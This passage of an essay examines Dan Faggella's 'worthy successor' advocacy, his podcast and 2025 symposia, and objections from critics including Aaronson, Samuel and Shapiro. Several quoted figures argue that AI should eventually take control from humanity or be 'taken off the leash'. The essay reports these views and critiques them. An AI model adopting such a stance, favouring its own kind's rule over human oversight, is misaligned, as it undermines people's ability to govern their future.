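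Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has worked on AI safety for many years, disagrees more fundamentally. According to Faggella, he thinks that humanity will be destroyed unless very strict control keeps AI as nothing more than a tool, and that posthuman value "just doesn't matter". He cares instead about his own consciousness and the continuation of his family line. A being as far beyond humans as humans are beyond earthworms, including in what it could experience, would not matter to him because it wasn't human.

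Faggella, who calls Yampolskiy a good friend, rejects this. He seems to think the same attitude would have looked absurd at any earlier stage. If fish had insisted that only fish mattered, they would have been wrong about everything valuable in human life. That is a good reply to the claim that posthuman experience has no value, but a father can admit that strangers' children matter as much as his own and still refuse to give up his own for them. Yampolskiy's warning about control also doesn't depend on his view of value. If an uncontrolled AI would probably destroy humanity and leave nothing worthwhile behind, Faggella has as much reason to fear it as Yampolskiy does.

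Some opponents of successionism argue that people may defend their own future without proving that it is the best one, just as a family may keep its house without proving that it makes better use of it than a richer family would. On this view, Faggella's comparison of human and posthuman value could be correct without giving anyone a duty to step aside.

But the founders of AI companies, or a sufficiently independent AI, could claim the same freedom to pursue their own goals without justifying them. If everyone just defends what they want, the strongest party wins, and that may not be humanity. Faggella could also return to step 1 and say that a right to keep steering the future is worth little to people who are about to lose the ability.

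Alexander offers a rule that would limit what the strong may do, based on basic rights to life, liberty and property. He imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than people and presumably conscious, yet he thinks people should fight back if they can, and he doesn't consider this prejudice against other species. He argues that aliens who would violate those rights are "not as superior to us as they think", and he would be most willing to accept AI successors that didn't want to replace people by force. The rule would not prevent a slower decline in which people voluntarily gave up their influence, one convenient step at a time.

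Alexander's other conditions differ from Faggella's. He wants successors to be conscious and hopes they will be distinct individuals, because millions of copies of one model might work more like a hive mind than a nation. He also hopes they will have art, philosophy and curiosity. Any ambitious AI would study physics, but music may be a by-product of how human brains work, and a machine built only to pursue one goal might have none. A single planet-sized mind with no interest in music could therefore satisfy Faggella's definition without meeting Alexander's hopes for individuality and art.

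The two agree that people probably can't avoid the choice by merging with AI. Alexander points to chess, where teams of grandmasters and computers beat computers alone for about ten years after Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, but eventually the humans no longer added anything. They also agree that a good successor won't appear by default. Alexander adds that making a successor people could be proud of takes the same kind of work as making one they could trust to decide humanity's fate.

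That trust would have to rest on evidence. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for giving AI most high-stakes decisions, but only once the systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. He also wants their values to change as they reflect. Faggella's definition includes no such test, and his own comparison suggests one would be hard to devise, since a goldfinch can't tell a good city council from a bad one. If the successor is as far above people as Faggella hopes, they may be unable to tell whether it is worthy until they have already handed over the future.

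## The podcast and the 2025 symposia: how inevitability shaped his advocacy

Since 2024, Faggella has asked scientists, philosophers and former officials what would make a successor worthy. According to the directory podm8, he launched The Trajectory on March 7, 2024, and released his interview with Bengio two days later. The first series, AGI Destinations, included guests who wanted no successor, or none yet. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, argued for a pause. Faggella titled his episode with the AI researcher Dileep George "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor".

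The Worthy Successor series, which began that July, addressed a narrower question. In the notes to an April 2025 episode, *Richard Ngo*, Faggella describes its subject as the kinds of posthuman intelligence that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Guests can propose almost any sort of mind, but this framing makes it awkward to answer that none deserves to. One of the show's three standing questions is what kind of posthuman future people are moving towards, or should be, which also leaves out the option of a human future.

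The assumption is plainer in the notes to another episode, Faggella's *Scott Aaronson*. According to the notes, AGI and the merger of people with machines are "going to radically expand the process of life beyond humanity", and the open question is how to make that go well. This claim is weaker than his forecast that humanity will fade out, because life could expand beyond people without replacing them.

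By May 2026, The Trajectory had released 57 episodes, counting the introduction. About half covered successors, and 17 dealt with governance or US-China relations.

| Series | First episode | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Destinations | March 2024 | 5 |
| Worthy Successor | July 2024 | 29 |
| AGI Governance | November 2024 | 12 |
| AI Safety Connect | March 2025 | 2 |
| US-China AGI Relations | May 2025 | 5 |
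| Early Experience of AGI | June 2025 | 3 |

### What the guests wanted

Faggella at first planned a short Worthy Successor series. He called the October 2024 interview with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach its "sixth and final installment", but resumed the series five months later. He titled Bach's episode "Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games" and the one with Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, "A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures" (a state space is the set of all the conditions a system could be in). Titles are only a host's shorthand, but these two suggest different targets. Being roughly right is enough if many posthuman futures would be good, but a near miss might be worth very little if a successor needs one particular strength, such as planning over immense spans of time.

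The British cosmologist Martin Rees came closer to Faggella's view in August 2025, in an episode titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". That condition is hard to check. In January 2026 the philosopher Susan Schneider discussed on The Trajectory how a fluent chatbot can convincingly imitate consciousness without being conscious. People who applied Rees's condition by judging machines on their conversation might step aside for something that experiences nothing.

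Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Mathematica, raised a deeper problem the following month when he argued that ideas such as goodness, suffering and moral progress may not apply outside the present human context. If he is right, Faggella's question about worthy successors may have no answer.

### Aaronson and the sea snail

The best record of a guest disagreeing with Faggella is *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, in which Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, describes their 85-minute conversation from September 2024, which was almost entirely about moral philosophy. Aaronson has no objection in principle to minds that aren't made of flesh, and he attacked "meat chauvinism" on the show. He disagreed with Faggella about whether people could recognize such a mind's morality.

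Faggella thought an AGI's values would probably be as incomprehensible to people as human values are to a sea snail, and that people need to make peace with this. Aaronson replied that some moral principles, such as the Golden Rule, may be universal, so that every thriving civilization would accept them just as it would accept that 5 is prime. He added that if our descendants' morality will be utterly alien, he finds it hard to have any preferences about their future and would rather enjoy life while he can.

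Faggella replied in the comments under Aaronson's post that he suspected the Golden Rule is mostly a mammalian habit with no close equivalent in minds thousands of times beyond ours. He hoped Aaronson was right about a fundamental moral truth that might protect people from AGI, but was "not wildly optimistic". Aaronson then told another reader that he had never claimed to be confident in universal morality, and had only said that the possibility should be considered. He pointed out that humans are the only animals known to understand complex numbers, and that this doesn't count against complex numbers.

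Even a universal Golden Rule might not protect humans from superhuman minds. People across many cultures have endorsed some version of it and still eaten fish, because they apply it mainly to one another. Superhuman minds could likewise treat one another impeccably and treat humans the way humans treat fish. Aaronson's hope requires the rule to protect the weak from the strong as well, and human history is poor evidence that it does.

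But his second reply causes trouble for Faggella. Calling a successor "worthy" is a moral judgment, and people would be no more able to make it than a goldfinch is to judge a city council. Faggella could answer that people need only recognize a few signs of value, such as consciousness, and can leave the rest to the successor. He would then have to explain why signs that humans chose would still matter to a mind whose values people can't understand.

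### San Francisco, June 2025

In June 2025 Faggella hosted about 100 invited guests at his Worthy Successor symposium in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025), the event was less about AI as a tool than about the posthuman transition, in which control of the world passes from humans to posthuman minds. The symposium's theme presupposed that something would follow humanity, though guests could debate what that should be.

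Futurism's *Perchance to Dream* quotes a LinkedIn post in which Faggella said he had gathered founders of AI companies worth between $100 million and $5 billion, along with "most of the important philosophical thinkers on AGI". The second claim is his praise for his own guests. Explaining to Wired why he had organized the event, he said that people at the big labs know AGI "is likely to end humanity" but "don't talk about it because the incentives don't permit it".

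"Know" is too strong a word, because the labs' own researchers disagree about the forecast. The labs had also publicly acknowledged the risk of extinction. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked it alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They had said much less about whether an end to human rule might be acceptable, or even good. His complaint is fair on that narrower point, because a company that sells AI to the public has little to gain from discussing whether AI should replace people.

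### New York, September 2025

Three months later he held a second symposium, at the New York Academy of Sciences. Samuel attended and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, along with people from think tanks that help shape the US government's AI policy. The organizers admitted her on condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name. This supports Faggella's complaint about incentives, since people from the labs would discuss the subject privately but preferred not to on the record.

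Brad Carson, a former congressman and senior Pentagon official, told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. "There is an option out there where AI is just a tool for us," he said. Faggella called him brave for coming and said Carson was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

This was hospitable, but it didn't address Carson's point. Carson had said that people have an option, and Faggella told him how many of those present wanted to take it. Faggella also conceded, in his joke, that nearly everyone outside the room would side with Carson. If most people would refuse a successor when asked, a successor is inevitable only if their refusal makes no difference.

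In his own talk, Faggella contrasted "cosmic questions" with those that would tie people's moral aspirations forever to "23 chromosomes" (humans have 23 pairs). He suggested that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and described it as a flame that humanity carries. He also suggested that if AI could carry it much further and produce kinds of bliss and moral value that people can't imagine, perhaps they should let it. The audience applauded loudly.

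The argument depends on AI being conscious, since otherwise it could not carry consciousness forward. It also assumes that humans and AI cannot both do so. AI could become conscious while humans survive, so the value of spreading consciousness through the galaxy is not in itself a reason for people to disappear.

Over drinks afterwards, Samuel found that the guests disagreed about what should happen to humans. A biologist wanted people to merge with AI. He wanted AI to work out how, then to "take it off the leash" and let it direct its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of people to make it through. A researcher at a major AI company told her that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" no humans surviving, because the systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

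The biologist's future sounds kinder, but he would hand control to the machine as completely as the researcher would. Most people would take no part in either future. Faggella doubts that a merger would keep people relevant for long.

### Samuel's new humanism, and the press

Samuel objects to the cosmic point of view itself. She writes in Vox that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to rank species on behalf of the universe, but it doesn't show that posthuman lives would be worthless, because conscious successors would be valuable to themselves too.

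She doesn't want to preserve people exactly as they are, either. In his encyclical on AI, Pope Leo XIV urges people to "remain profoundly human", which she finds insufficient because humans have never stopped changing. Farming altered the shape of our jaws, and algorithms are now altering our attention. She calls for a new humanism concerned with what people want their species to become, a question earlier humanists avoided. She and Faggella agree that the human form isn't fixed, but she thinks people should choose the changes for their own reasons, while he asks whether something else might have a better claim to the future.

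Her description of the movement fits some members better than others. She says successionists think even aligning AI with human values is wrong, and she warns that several of their wealthy supporters want to escape democratic government by founding colonies in space or private cities on Earth. Her examples are mostly accelerationists and their backers, such as the investor Marc Andreessen. Faggella shares their belief that something will surpass humanity, but he wants treaties.

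Other coverage differs on how common such views are. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a Wall Street Journal essay in which David A. Price called indifference to humanity's displacement "a niche position in the AI world" with some influential believers. Samuel says it isn't fringe. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* covers the same essay, but the headline goes further than the article, which says some of these figures are "pretty okay with" such an outcome. Faggella fits neither description well, because he hopes for one kind of successor and fears the others.

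### Whether the forecast helps to fulfill itself

A forecast of what people will do can change what they do, as when depositors who expect a bank run withdraw their money and cause one. Suppose each of ten AI companies would stop short of superintelligence if it expected the other nine to stop. They will all stop if they all expect restraint, but if they all believe that nobody can prevent superintelligence, they will all carry on and make that belief true, even though each would have preferred to stop.

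Some people who build AI do talk like this. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with someone at a big lab who expected that, with luck, a benevolent AI would rule over a permanently powerless humanity. He told her this was "not my preferred outcome", but that superintelligence was something "we cannot stop at this point". He said it casually and seems not to have considered refusing, though he worked in one of the few places where a refusal might have mattered. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed man, and nothing suggests that he got the idea from Faggella.

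Faggella's influence is hard to measure. A new episode of The Trajectory has a small audience, which one directory estimates at 3,800 to 17,000 listeners in the first month or so. But he chose his symposium guests from the labs and policy circles, where expectations matter most. Qureshi (2026) introduces an interview with Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers San Francisco's AI scene and found techno-determinism and a belief in building humanity's "worthy successor" among the motives of the people in it. That belief is older than Faggella's events, however. In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for wanting to keep digital minds from taking over.

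Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, rejects the inference. He once believed that machines should replace people and still expects them to surpass humans at nearly everything, but he denies that replacement follows. He argues that people want to go on existing, so nobody can make money from replacing them, and "No AI God will get investors". This is his weakest point, because investors are paying for useful machines, and he admits that humanity might give itself up through many small compromises, though he isn't convinced that it will.

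He is more convincing when he asks who decided that a superior being must take over. He also accuses Faggella of misanthropy, and of needing humanity to be "inferior, unworthy, and irredeemable". Faggella's argument depends only on humanity being inferior. A person can love humanity and still think something better is possible, and Faggella's wish for a pleasant ending suggests he is fond of people.

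The belief that posthumans would soon displace people can also be a reason not to create them. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) argues that people could not live alongside posthumans for long, because people would be useless to the new species and would use up resources it wanted. Faggella expects much the same once AGI exists. Torres concludes that wanting posthumans of any kind is dangerous, including the upgraded humans whom many critics of successionism would welcome.

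Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, rejects machine successors but defends gradual, democratic enhancement, which is close to what Faggella imagined in 2013. Hughes argues that nothing obliges people to create beings that will replace or govern them. He adds that people who live under a successor they can't understand are still ruled by it, even if it is benevolent.

Faggella has not treated inevitability as settled. When he interviewed the complexity theorist Francis Heylighen in February 2026, he asked whether the transition was inevitable and what could derail it. According to one directory's summary, Heylighen saw a strong tendency toward greater complexity but no guaranteed endpoint, and thought politics or a catastrophe could halt progress. Faggella also had Carson on the podcast in autumn 2025 to discuss US-China competition. The governance series has featured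 Connor Leahy on "slamming the brakes" and Andrea Miotti on a "human-first" future. In the same series, the Chinese public policy scholar Xue Lan explained how the United Nations, companies and safety institutes could form overlapping layers of control, as Faggella notes in *Dean Xue Lan*. In spring 2026, Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology argued that AGI requires new global coordination.

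These interviews show which ideas Faggella thinks are worth discussing, but not which rules he would support. They also raise a problem for his position, because if countries can coordinate well enough to delay a successor, it is unclear why they couldn't keep delaying it.

He could reply that a ban fails if even one successor ever appears. If a worldwide agreement had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 36% chance of lasting 50 years and less than a 2% chance of lasting 200. On those assumptions, some successor is close to inevitable in the long run, and a wise government would use the delay to prepare for one.

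The result depends heavily on the 2% annual risk, which is only an illustration. If inspections and habit lowered that risk to 0.1%, the agreement would have about an 82% chance of lasting two centuries. The belief that no agreement can last would itself raise the risk, because a government that expects others to cheat has more reason to cheat first.
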